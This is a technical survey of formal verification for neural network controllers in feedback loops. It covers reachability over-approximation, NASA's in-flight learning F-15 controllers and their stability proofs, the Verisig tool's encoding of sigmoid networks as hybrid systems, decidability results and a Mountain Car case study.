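# Closed-loop verification of neural network controllers: Verisig, NNV and the assumption of fixed weights

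## The control loop and what it means to verify it

A neural network controller is a trained network that maps measurements of a physical system to commands that control it. Engineers have trained such networks to keep a car a safe distance from the one ahead, turn an aircraft out of another's path and dock a simulated spacecraft. Closed-loop verification means trying to prove by computation that the network and the physical system together behave safely from every starting condition in a stated range. Verisig and NNV are two software tools for doing this. Like nearly all such tools, they analyse a network whose training has ended, and their proofs hold only for that network.

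Control engineers call the physical system the plant and describe it with differential equations, which give its rate of change at each instant, or difference equations, which give its next state from its present one. The plant and controller feed into each other and together form the closed loop, while "open loop" means the network studied on its own. The network's weights are all its trained parameters, including biases. They are fixed if the analyst knows them when making the proof and they stay the same in operation. Online learning is any change to the weights after deployment, whether continuous or in occasional updates.

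### One turn of the loop

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a verification tool of that name, describes the cycle formally. At regular intervals the controller takes a sensor reading and converts it into the form the network needs, for instance by turning two positions into a relative distance. The network computes an output, which a last step converts into a command, typically by limiting it to what the motor or rudder can deliver. The command then stays constant until the next reading, while the plant moves according to its differential equation. The time between two outputs is the control period.

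*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) points out that in practice the command must be held between evaluations, because no computer can evaluate the network at every instant. The plant therefore moves smoothly while the command jumps. Such models, which follow differential equations within a mode and can jump between modes, are called hybrid systems.

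*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly friendly competition among verification tools, includes a cruise-control problem. A network of five layers with 20 neurons each reads the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and outputs an acceleration command every 0.1 seconds. The car ahead suddenly brakes, and the tools must show that for the next 5 seconds the distance stays at or above 10 plus 1.4 times the car's own speed, for a whole range of starting positions and speeds. The network runs 50 times in those 5 seconds, and its earlier commands affect the later states it reads.

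### What there is to prove

The cruise-control requirement is an avoid property, which means that no trajectory (a path of the system from an allowed starting state) may enter a set of unsafe states. Under a reach property, every trajectory must arrive in a goal set. Many problems combine the two. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a cart with a rotating weight must stay inside a box for 20 seconds. In another, a simple model of a car must reach a small region, at nearly zero speed, within 10 seconds. The length of time that a proof covers is called its horizon.

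Papers define "reach" differently, and the choice of definition can change the verification result. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) requires all trajectories to be in the target at the final time. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) allows trajectories from different starting states to reach the target at different times within the horizon. An oscillating plant could enter its target and leave before the final time, which would satisfy the second definition but not the first.

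### Testing samples trajectories, reachability covers them

One way to check a loop is to simulate it from many starting states. Akinwande and colleagues note that industry relies widely on simulation because it scales well. Simulation can expose a failure, but the starting states form a continuum, so any finite number of simulations leaves nearly all of them untried.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) shows how much this matters. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had compressed a very large table of turn advisories into 45 small networks, which issue one advisory a second. Bak and Tran assumed favorable conditions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They then worked backwards from near-collision states to look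 for a starting state that leads to one. Their program usually found such a starting state in under a minute, and replaying it on the original networks confirmed the near collision.

For comparison, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for each of two situations. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained an average of 17.07 unsafe paths. With the aircraft also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained no failures. An engineer who ran only one of those batches would have seen no sign that the system was unsafe. The simulations also missed failures at higher speeds. In the vertical case, the fastest own aircraft in any simulated failure flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 964.

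Reachability analysis starts from the whole set of allowed initial states instead of a single one. The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states the closed loop can be in at that time. If it contains no unsafe state at any time during the horizon, no trajectory reaches an unsafe state in that period. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes the usual procedure as unrolling the loop, which means passing the set through the network, passing the result through the plant for one control period, and repeating.

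The exact reachable set cannot be computed for most nonlinear plants. Wang and colleagues point out that the reachability problem is undecidable even for nonlinear difference equations, so no algorithm can settle every case. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains the reachable set and may be larger. This is enough for a proof, because if the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set, and if the over-approximation lies inside the goal, so does the reachable set.

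An overlap between the over-approximation and the unsafe states does not prove that the loop is unsafe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the loop never enters. A verification run can therefore end in three ways, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) labels "verified" (the property holds), "falsified" (the tool has found a violation) and "unknown" (neither). A violation found by numerical simulation still needs checking, because simulation is inexact. In the 2026 competition, the team behind CORA, a reachability tool from Munich, simulated random runs and then confirmed any violating run with set-based analysis.

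A verification method is sound if it never calls an unsafe system safe, and complete if it always settles the question. Over-approximation makes a method sound but incomplete. Bak and Tran claim that their search is both sound and complete, in a particular sense. They round the measurements to a grid before passing them to the networks, and refine the grid whenever the proof fails. Eventually they either find a collision in the original system or prove the rounded system safe, which does not prove the original safe.

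### A small loop, worked by hand

A loop with one state is enough to show most of what goes wrong. Let the plant be

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k),

where x is the state, u the command and k counts control periods. Left alone, x grows by a fifth at every step. The controller is a network with two neurons,

u = −w(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), with w = 0.5,

where ReLU is the function that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any x one of the two neurons is at zero, and the formula reduces to u = −wx, here −0.5x. The initial set is the interval [−0.5, 0.5], and "safe" means that x stays between −1 and 1.

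Substituting the command into the plant gives x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.5x(k) = 0.7x(k). The largest possible size of x falls from 0.5 to 0.35 and then to 0.245. The loop is safe, and in this case for ever, because after one step the whole set lies inside the set it started from. (The 0.7 contains the weight w, and a different w would make a different loop.)

Analysis of the network alone can prove that its command always opposes the state and never exceeds 0.25 in size while x is between −0.5 and 0.5. But if the same network is connected to a plant with x(k+1) = 1.6x(k) + u(k), the closed loop becomes x(k+1) = 1.1x(k), and a state that starts at 0.5 passes 1 at the eighth step. Both open-loop properties still hold because the network has not changed.

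ACAS Xu has the same gap, though it is harder to see. Much of the research on its networks concerns properties such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn". Such a property constrains a single run of the network. Whether the turn prevents the collision depends on how the aircraft responds and on the advisories the networks issue over the following seconds. In one of the failures Bak and Tran found, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the advisories turned it back into the intruder's path.

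*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) argues that engineers usually can't refine the requirements on a system into requirements on its neural network, as conventional safety engineering roughly does for a system's parts, because most of the time nobody can write down a correct and comprehensive specification of what the network should do. On this account, writing better properties for the network usually won't close the gap. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead uses a model of the plant to work out which outputs should count as safe. In either case, the analysis has to include the plant. VNN-COMP covers the verification of networks on their own, while closed loops have a separate competition category, which Sasaki and colleagues report on.

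### Why over-approximations grow

Good tools exist for bounding a network's output and for bounding a plant's motion, but alternating between them fails at the second step on the small loop.

Suppose the tool's only information about x is that it lies between −b and b. The network analysis returns a range for the command u, from −0.5b to 0.5b. The plant analysis then combines any x in the first range with any u in the second. The term 1.2x can be as large as 1.2b and u as large as 0.5b, so the new bound is 1.7b.

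| Step | True bound on the size of x | Bound when x and u vary separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 1.445 |

At step 2 the computed bound exceeds 1 and the verdict is "unknown", even though the loop's actual state shrinks by 30 percent each step.

The ranges computed for the command and for 1.2x were both exact. A better network verifier would not help, because the error comes from combining them. The bound of 0.85 assumes that x = 0.5 can occur together with u = +0.25, but at x = 0.5 the controller outputs −0.25. The analysis keeps the two ranges but discards the relation between x and u, which is what makes the controller work. Jafarpour and colleagues say this approach treats the controller as an adversary, free to choose the worst command at every state. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) explains that any looseness in the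 output bounds compounds over time, because outputs influence the next inputs.

One remedy is to cut the initial set into pieces and analyse each separately. With the two halves [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5], the bound is 0.845 at step 2, which is safe, but it rises to 1.31 at step 3. The width of every piece still grows by a factor of 1.7 per step, so doubling the number of pieces adds only about 1.3 steps. Several state variables require far more pieces, because the number of pieces multiplies across the dimensions.

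The other remedy is to keep the relation between the state and the command. If the state is written as x = 0.5a, with a between −1 and 1, the command is −0.25a and the next state is 0.6a − 0.25a = 0.35a, which is exact. Several standard set representations can carry shared variables like a. A star set, the representation used in NNV, is a centre plus a weighted sum of vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. A zonotope is the special case in which each weight ranges freely over its own interval. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error, and it can express the command as an approximate function of the state. These representations help only if the tool keeps the same variables when it passes sets between the network and the plant.

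Wang and colleagues divide the existing tools along this line, into those that bound only the range of the reachable set and those that approximate the state as a function of the initial state. They favour the second kind, which includes their own tool, and expect it to cope better with large initial sets, strongly nonlinear plants and long horizons. They also acknowledge that range-based tools often do well on simple problems, are easier to prove correct and can reuse mature software, while the polynomials of the functional approach take a lot of computation. The functional approach also does not remove the growth altogether. The error interval of a Taylor model is a box, and a rotated box has to be enclosed in a new, larger box. These enlargements add up over many steps, a problem called the wrapping effect.

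## Flight controllers that learned in the air, and the first attempts to verify them (before 2018)

In the small loop above, the weight w was 0.5 at every step. In a controller that keeps learning, w changes over time, as the state does, and a proof has to account for both. NASA flew such a controller in 2006, twelve years before the first work on Verisig. Its Intelligent Flight Control System project was meant to keep an aircraft controllable after a control surface jams or the airframe is damaged.

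### What NASA flew, and when

The test aircraft was a modified F-15B with two small wings, called canards, ahead of the main wing. All commands from the pilot's stick to the control surfaces passed through computers, with no mechanical link, so engineers could swap control laws and simulate damage in software.

The project's first network stored the aircraft's stability and control derivatives and did not learn in flight. These derivatives describe how strongly the forces and moments on the aircraft respond to variables such as its angle to the airflow or the position of a tail surface. A conventional controller used them to compute its gains. *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* (Davidson, Bosworth and colleagues, 2003) reports that the network first flew passively, with its output sent only to recording instruments. It then supplied the derivatives to the controller in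 flights that ended in April 1999, during which the pilot could quickly switch back to a conventional mode.

Engineers had mistakenly trained the network's fixed weights on data for square engine nozzles, when the aircraft had round ones. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that nobody noticed the error, which explained the poor pitch handling, until after the 1999 flights. When the project restarted in 2001, the team left the error in place to see whether a learning network could find it.

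That learning network, the Dynamic Cell Structure, flew in the summer of 2003. A separate algorithm estimated the derivatives from the aircraft's motion and flagged the estimates that passed its confidence tests, and the network learned only from those. During a 15-second automatic manoeuvre, the algorithm and the network together detected a change in one derivative after about four seconds. The estimated correction to another, the pitching moment due to angle of attack, was more than half the stored value. The aircraft recorded these corrections and sent them to the ground, but never passed them to the controller. Williams-Hayes used simulations to argue that they would have improved the handling.

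The second-generation system, which flew in early 2006, did put learning inside the control loop. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe three small networks, with 7 weights for pitch, 6 for roll and 10 for yaw. Each output was a weighted sum of inputs such as the pilot's command and the tracking error. Every 0.0125 seconds, the software changed each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input, with a damping term. Engineers capped the size of the weights and added dead zones, ranges of small error in which learning stopped.

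For the test, the software froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. Two pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). With learning off, one pilot gave a 6 and a 5 on the first attempt, but both pilots gave ratings between 2 and 4 on all later attempts, apparently because they had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, which left the network little to improve. With learning on, pitch response generally improved, but one pilot gave roll control a 7 in two of his three tests because the aircraft began to oscillate in roll as he tried to correct it.

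Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation mainly to a weight in the pitch network that fed roll commands into pitch. A larger value of one roll weight would have offset the problem, but that weight did not adapt because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation. The dead zone blocked learning from small errors to prevent overlearning.

A second test made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing how the canards responded to the angle of attack. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the measured stability margins, which are how far the loop's gain or phase can shift before the loop becomes unstable. At the largest failure flown with learning, the phase margin rose from 17.4 degrees without learning to 46.3 with it, and the gain margin rose from 1.7 to 5.0 decibels.

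The weights did not always settle. When the pilot repeated one manoeuvre, they kept changing and one reached its limit. The loop gain also kept rising, and Bosworth warned that this could eventually excite vibrations in the airframe. The standard method for computing margins requires a controller that does not change over time, so he fixed the weights, "somewhat arbitrarily", at their average over the manoeuvre. He compared weights from different moments and judged the approximation reasonable, but the margins he computed are for the controller with fixed weights rather than the one that was still learning.

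### How NASA proposed to check the networks

In *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) set out separate checks for the two kinds of network. For a pretrained network, they recommend examining the training data, comparing outputs with the desired values, looking for unexpected jumps between data points and confirming that loading the software does not alter the weights. These checks can miss errors like the nozzle mistake, because a network can reproduce its training data accurately, with its weights unaltered, and still describe the wrong aircraft.

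For a network that learns in flight, they recommended checking the stability proofs of the learning algorithm and measuring how long the network takes to adapt. They said that they did not cover such networks comprehensively and that NASA was still researching the methods.

Some of the protection had to work during flight. The 2003 system had a safety monitor that compared sums of the derivatives with stored limits and switched out of the experimental mode if an error was too large or lasted too long. For the second-generation system, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues proposed another tool, which treats the network's weights as uncertain and computes a confidence interval around its output. In their simulation of a canard failure, the interval widened sharply and then narrowed as the network adapted. The interval's width helps show whether the network has finished adjusting, but a narrow interval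 does not show that the aircraft will stay safe.

Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues wrote in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that adaptive controllers must be proven highly safe and reliable before they are used in safety-critical aerospace applications. Jacklin (2008) noted in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that controllers with learning algorithms had still not reached commercial deployment, and attributed this to the certification process.

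### Why the tracking error stays bounded

The stability proofs concern a design called model-reference adaptive control. A reference model computes how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's command, and the tracking error is the difference between that response and the actual one. An ordinary controller acts to reduce this error, while the network adds a term meant to cancel the effect of the damage. An update law changes the network's weights according to the tracking error.

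A version with one weight shows the argument. Let e be the tracking error, w the weight and β the network's input, so that the network's output is wβ. Suppose that the effect of the damage is w\*β, where w\* is constant but unknown. The error then follows

de/dt = −ke + (w − w\*)β,

where the positive number k is the strength of the ordinary controller. The update law is

dw/dt = −γβe,

where γ is the learning rate. This law needs only β and e, which the controller can measure, and not w\*. Now consider the quantity

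V = e²/2 + (w − w\*)²/(2γ).

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −ke² + e(w − w\*)β − (w − w\*)βe = −ke².

The update law is chosen so that the two terms containing the unknown w\* cancel. V therefore never increases, and because it is also never negative, it is a Lyapunov function. The error never exceeds √(2V(0)), where V(0) is the initial value of V, and the weight stays bounded too. If β is bounded, the error also goes to zero over time.

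The argument assumes that some constant weight, w\*, reproduces the damage exactly. A small network may have no such weight, and w\* changes if the damage gets worse. The equations also update the weight continuously and without restriction, whereas NASA's software updated it in steps, with dead zones and caps. Even when every assumption holds, w need not approach w\*. For instance, if β is zero, the weight stops changing, whatever its value.

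Proving that the error is bounded is also weaker than proving that the aircraft never enters a particular unsafe set. Suppose γ = 100, the initial error is zero, and any error above 0.5 is unsafe. If w starts 2 away from w\*, then V(0) = 0.02 and the error never exceeds 0.2, which is safe. If w starts 10 away, V(0) = 0.5 and the guaranteed bound is 1, so the proof no longer rules out an unsafe error. Because the bound depends on the amount of damage, an engineer has to limit the possible damage in advance to get a safety guarantee. If the unsafe set is defined by the aircraft's actual state, such as its angle of attack, the guarantee also requires a bound on the reference model's response.

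A higher learning rate would tighten the bound in theory. Ashish Tiwari's *Formally Analyzing Adaptive Flight Control* reports a simulation with a rate of 10,000 in which tracking improved drastically, but high-frequency oscillations appeared in yaw and, more weakly, in pitch and roll.

### Tiwari's proof with the weights as variables

In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (2010), Tiwari used a computer to search for such proofs. He modelled a direct adaptive controller, which corrects the command without first identifying what has changed in the aircraft. He wrote the update law as differential equations alongside those of the aircraft, so the weights were state variables. The simplified model contains the tracking error, its integral over time, the weights, the network's basis functions (the quantities that the weights multiply) and the unknown effect of the damage.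 The gain matrices are diagonal, so he could analyse roll, pitch and yaw separately.

For one axis, let e be the error, s its integral and d the network's output minus the effect of the damage. The equations are de/dt = −Kₚe − Kᵢs + d and ds/dt = e, where Kₚ and Kᵢ are the gains of the ordinary controller. Tiwari fixed the form of the proof in advance and left some numbers open. His template for the assumption was d² ≤ a, for the guarantee e² ≤ c, and for the Lyapunov function V = e² + bs². What remained was an exists-forall question:

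*Do positive numbers a, b, c and ε exist such that, for all e, s and d with d² ≤ a and e² > c, dV/dt < −ε?*

If they do, a large error cannot last, because V would eventually fall below zero, which is impossible. QEPCAD, a program that solves formulas of this kind over the real numbers, returned b = 10 and a = c = ε = 1. Whenever the network's output stays within 1 of the damage's effect, the error keeps returning to 1 or less, regardless of the initial weights, the basis functions or the type of damage.

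The formula is small enough to check by hand. Differentiating V gives

dV/dt = −2Kₚe² + 2(b − Kᵢ)es + 2ed.

The integral s can be arbitrarily large, so the middle term must be zero, which requires b = Kᵢ. With the paper's printed gains, Kᵢ is 12.25 for roll, 6.25 for pitch and 4 for yaw, so the printed b = 10 is wrong for all three axes. Setting b = Kᵢ on each axis fixes the proof, and the stated guarantee still holds. A second result, which drops the assumption on d, bounds e² in the limit by 0.05d². With the printed gains, this template gives the coefficient 0.05 only for roll. The coefficient must be about 0.08 for pitch and 0.125 for yaw.

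The reduction to d also made the problem solvable. Because the weights appear only through d, QEPCAD had to handle only three variables, however many weights the network had. But the reduction also means that the first proof never uses the update law. It assumes that the network approximates the damage well, which is what the learning is supposed to achieve.

A third analysis, by Tiwari, does include the update law. He held the damage and the basis functions constant, which makes the system linear, and used QEPCAD to show that the system settles whatever constant values the basis functions take. The weights then remain bounded. He considered constant damage reasonable but called constant basis functions a strong assumption. Basis functions can depend on the aircraft's motion and commands, so holding them constant leaves out most manoeuvres.

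In his slides, Tiwari let the basis functions vary within a bound and added a term for the distance between the weights and their ideal values, as in the one-weight argument. The error, its integral and the weights are guaranteed to stay in the resulting region only while the error is above a threshold. Below the threshold, the result does not rule out drift in the weights.

Even the first guarantee shows only that the next excursion will end, not how large it can get, because V may rise while the error is small. It is therefore not a safety property like the avoid properties described earlier. The method can handle avoid properties, and Tiwari gives the proof rule for them, but his results for this controller concern stability. He also wrote that models with five variables were sometimes too large for the automated tools of the time, and described QEPCAD as unreliable in practice.

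Tiwari also examined indirect controllers, which learn a model of the damaged aircraft and then use it to choose commands. His example used recursive least squares, a standard method for estimating unknown parameters from a stream of measurements. If the measurements are all at right angles to the parameter vector being estimated, the estimate never improves. With random fluctuations of 0.1 percent in the data, an error of 10 percent remained after 10,000 updates. Tiwari found nearly this situation in his model of a flight controller that combined direct and indirect learning.

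### The turn to networks trained offline

The learning networks on the F-15 had 23 weights in total. The cruise-control network described earlier has roughly 1,800, and treating each weight as an additional state variable would make the problem far too large for QEPCAD to solve. Later tools could handle larger networks, but only if the weights stayed fixed during operation. Fixed weights are constants in the calculation, so a tool has to track only the states of the plant and the values passing through the network.

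*NNV Design Studio*, a page from Verivital Labs, the Vanderbilt University group that developed NNV, illustrates the change. Its examples include the ACAS Xu networks, a cruise controller, an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning, and large image classifiers. None of the features it lists handles weights that change during operation.

Verivital Labs says part of the funding came from Assured Autonomy, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme's theme was "continual assurance", which suggests guarantees that are maintained while a system operates.

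## Verisig (2018–2019): a sigmoid network rewritten as differential equations

By 2017, solvers such as Reluplex could prove properties of a trained network with several layers and a few hundred neurons per layer, as long as the neurons were ReLUs. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a solver can search the linear pieces for an input that violates the property. This search does not work for most plants, because their equations contain cosines, tangents and products of variables. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019) note in *Verisig* that these solvers extend to closed loops only in special cases, such as linear plants in discrete time. An engineer could train a ReLU network to imitate the plant and give both networks to the solver, but it is unclear how a proof about the imitation would carry over to the plant.

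The Verisig group at the University of Pennsylvania turned the network into differential equations, so that a tool built for analysing plants could analyse the whole loop.

In the Verisig preprint, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) claimed to be the first to verify properties of closed loops with deep neural network controllers. The published version does not repeat the claim, and several groups worked on the problem in 2018. Dutta and colleagues, whose tool Sherlock bounds the output of a ReLU network, were extending their method to closed loops. Tuncali and colleagues had a method that searches for a barrier, a boundary around the safe states that no trajectory crosses. A few days before the Verisig preprint, Sun and colleagues (2018) described in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* how to compute safe starting positions for a robot that steers by laser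 range readings. They reduced the robot and its surroundings to a finite-state model, which they then searched.

### One neuron as a differential equation

Verisig works on networks whose neurons apply the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The slope of this curve depends only on its height:

dσ/dx = σ(1 − σ).

Ivanov and colleagues introduce an artificial time t and define g(t) = σ(tx), where x is the neuron's input. At t = 0 the sigmoid's argument is zero, so g(0) = 1/2 whatever x is. At t = 1, g(1) = σ(x), which is the neuron's output. In between, the chain rule gives

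dg/dt = xg(1 − g).

A tool that starts at 1/2 and follows this equation for one unit of time therefore arrives at the neuron's output. The path for x = 2 is as follows.

| t | g | dg/dt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.622 | 0.470 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.393 |
| 0.75 | 0.818 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.210 |

This method is useful for sets of inputs, though for a single input it is a roundabout way to compute σ(2). The right-hand side of the equation has no exponential, only products of x and g, and tools for nonlinear plants already handle such equations. The input x can be a state that starts anywhere in an interval and has a zero rate of change. If x lies between 1 and 2, the reachable set of g at t = 1 is the interval from 0.731 to 0.881, which is exactly the set of outputs the neuron can produce.

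The same construction works for tanh, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1. If g(t) = tanh(tx), then g(0) = 0 and dg/dt = x(1 − g²).

### Layers become modes

A layer of N neurons needs N copies of this equation, all running at once. Each neuron has two states, which can be written P and J. P is the value that travels from 1/2 to the neuron's output, and J holds the neuron's input, the weighted sum that x stood for above. While a layer is being computed, each neuron follows

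dP/dt = J·P(1 − P), dJ/dt = 0.

When the clock reaches 1, every P equals its neuron's output, and the hybrid system jumps to the mode for the next layer. The jump is where the weights come in. It sets the new inputs to

J = WP + b,

where W is the next layer's weight matrix and b its vector of biases, and then returns every P to 1/2 and the clock to 0.

Two modes take no time. The starting mode holds the measurements and jumps immediately, loading the first layer's weighted sums into J. In the final mode, the output u is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, with no sigmoid. A network with L layers, including this linear output layer, has L − 1 hidden layers with one mode for each, so the two extra modes bring the total to L + 1. There are 2N states, plus the clock and the output.

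Ivanov and colleagues give a small example with two measurements, y₁ between 2 and 3 and y₂ between 1 and 2. The jump out of the starting mode sets J₁ = 0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1 and J₂ = 0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2. The two neurons then run for one unit of time, and the last jump sets u = 3P₁ + 5P₂. All the weights are positive, so u is smallest when both measurements are smallest, which makes J₁ and J₂ both 0.9 and u about 5.69. It is largest when both measurements are largest, which makes J₁ 1.4, J₂ 1.5 and u about 6.49. The hybrid system has exactly this range of outputs.

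In a larger network with weights of both signs, the range can't be read off this way, so a reachability tool has to compute it. The translation still adds no error. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the reachable set of u in the final mode is exactly the set of outputs the network can produce, so any over-approximation comes from the tool that analyses the hybrid system.

### Joining the network to the plant

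The plant is also a hybrid system, so it and the network can be combined into one. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019) call the connecting jumps "glue" in *Demo*, a two-page description of the software. One jump leads from each plant mode to the network's starting mode, and another leads back from the network's final mode. If the controller runs at regular intervals, the jump into the network occurs at the end of each control period. This jump can also rescale the measurements for the network's input.

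The combined system needs two clocks. One measures physical time and stops while the network's modes run, and the other measures the artificial time inside the network. The plant's state therefore does not change while the controller computes. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues point out in the journal version, *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020), that this treats the computation as instantaneous. A model with a realistic delay would also have to keep applying the old command until the new one is ready.

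Verisig is a translator written in Python. The user supplies the network, the plant, the glue and the property, and Verisig writes a model file for Flow\*, a reachability tool for nonlinear hybrid systems. Flow\* encloses the reachable set in Taylor models. Because the network and the plant are parts of one system, Flow\* can carry the same variables through both. It can therefore preserve the relation between state and command, which was lost in the small loop when each had a separate range.

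Another tool, dReach, can analyse the same hybrid system and offers a stronger theoretical guarantee, but in the group's trials it handled at most a few dozen variables, while Flow\* handled a few hundred. The group used Flow\* for all the reported proofs.

Flow\*'s error grows with the size of the weights, because larger weights make the inputs J larger and more uncertain, and J multiplies the whole right-hand side of each neuron's equation. For their first case study, Ivanov and colleagues kept the norm of the sigmoid weights below 1 during training, mainly to keep this error small, though they say it also improved the training. They report in the preprint that none of their experiments had shown large approximation errors. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they had trained at least one of the networks to suit the tool. They also say in the same paper that large errors forced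 them to split the set of starting states.

### Which questions an algorithm can settle

Ivanov and colleagues ask whether the problem is decidable, meaning whether some algorithm can settle every case. Alfred Tarski found such an algorithm for statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison, the kind of formula that QEPCAD solved for Tiwari. Sigmoid networks fall outside this class because the sigmoid function contains an exponential. Their decidability results all concern the network alone.

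For a network with any number of layers, they show that the question can be written as a formula with exponentials, and that it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. *On Decidability of Time-bounded Reachability in CTMDPs* (2020) states the conjecture for any n complex numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are. The conjecture claims that at least n of these numbers and their n exponentials are not linked by any nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients.

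For a network with one hidden layer, the result does not depend on the conjecture. Rescaling the measurements turns rational weights into whole numbers, so a term such as e^(−3y) can be written as z³, with z = e^(−y). The formula then contains only powers of the new variables, which Tarski's algorithm can handle. With a second hidden layer, the exponents contain the outputs of other sigmoids, so the substitution fails.

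The one-layer theorem requires each measurement to range over an interval. It also requires e to give a rational number when raised to any hidden bias or any rescaled interval end. The group calls this mild because slightly altered weights will satisfy it, but the proof would then be about a different network. In the journal version, the group suggests widening the input intervals instead. This is sound because a proof for a wider interval covers the narrower one, but it doesn't help with the biases. The published theorem also describes all the network's parameters as rational. Taken literally, this restricts it to networks whose hidden biases are all zero, because e^b is irrational for every nonzero rational b. The preprint avoids this problem by requiring only the first layer's weight matrix to be rational.

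The problem is also δ-decidable for general networks, a result that needs no conjecture. This means an algorithm can always settle the question if it may loosen every constraint by a small chosen amount δ. Near the boundary between safe and unsafe, the algorithm may report a violation that exists only in the loosened problem.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, later showed that the connection with exponentials holds in both directions. An algorithm that decided every question about networks that can mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU would also solve Tarski's exponential function problem, which has been open since the 1950s. Their proof needs the logarithmic neurons, so it does not show that sigmoid networks alone are this hard. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still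 lists Tarski's problem as open.

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that when time is unlimited, no algorithm can decide reachability in every case for ReLU controllers, even if the plant is trivial, all the weights are whole numbers and there is only one starting state. Over a fixed number of steps, reachability is decidable for a trivial plant because the loop is equivalent to a deeper ReLU network.

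These results do not describe Flow\* itself, which has no decidability guarantee and can return "unknown" even when the question is decidable in principle.

### Mountain Car

The group tested Verisig on two closed loops. The table gives the sizes and results. Each total time is the sum of the times the group reported for the separate runs.

| | Mountain Car | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2, with 16 sigmoid neurons each | 2, with 20 tanh neurons each |
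| Initial set | Position −0.6 to −0.4, velocity 0 | Up to 0.05 m from the plan in x and in y, other states 0 |
| Pieces of the initial set | 13 | 16 |
| Pieces verified | 12 | 16 |
| Time per verified piece | 465 to 1,424 seconds | 647 to 3,534 seconds |
| Total time for verified pieces | About 3 hours | About 7.5 hours |
| Steps covered | At most 112 | 30 |

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A car starts in a valley and has to climb the hill on its right. At each step its position p changes by the velocity v, and v changes by

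0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p),

where the command u lies between −1 and 1. The engine can change the velocity by at most 0.0015 per step, while the slope can change it by up to 0.0025. The car therefore has to back up the opposite hill first to gather momentum.

Each step subtracts 0.1u² from the reward, and reaching the goal adds 100. By convention, a controller has solved the task if its average reward over 100 test runs is at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues set a stricter requirement, a reward of at least 90 from every starting position, which rules out controllers that meet the average but do badly from a small range of positions.

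Flow\* could not cover the whole range of starting positions in one run. The network gives strong backward commands from the far left and weak ones further right, and a single set containing all of these grows too fast. The group cut the range by hand into 13 pieces, between 0.005 and 0.03 wide, and describes this as the most laborious part of using Verisig. If a piece is too large, the error grows and the tool has to follow both the case where the car hits the edge of the track and the case where it doesn't. Pieces that are too small require too many runs, although the runs are independent, so a user can do them in parallel.

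For ten of the pieces, which cover starting positions from −0.57 to −0.40, Flow\* proved that the car reaches the goal within 100 steps. The reward requirement then follows, because 100 steps at full power reduce the reward by only 10. The car needed up to 109 and 112 steps from the two pieces between −0.59 and −0.57, so for those the proof also had to show that the car does not use full power throughout.

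The proof failed for starting positions between −0.60 and −0.59. The group simulated the car from −0.6 and found a real violation, a reward of 88. The car must have reached the top to earn a positive reward, but it lost too much reward on the way. The group suspects that few training runs began in that range and suggests retraining with more runs that start there.

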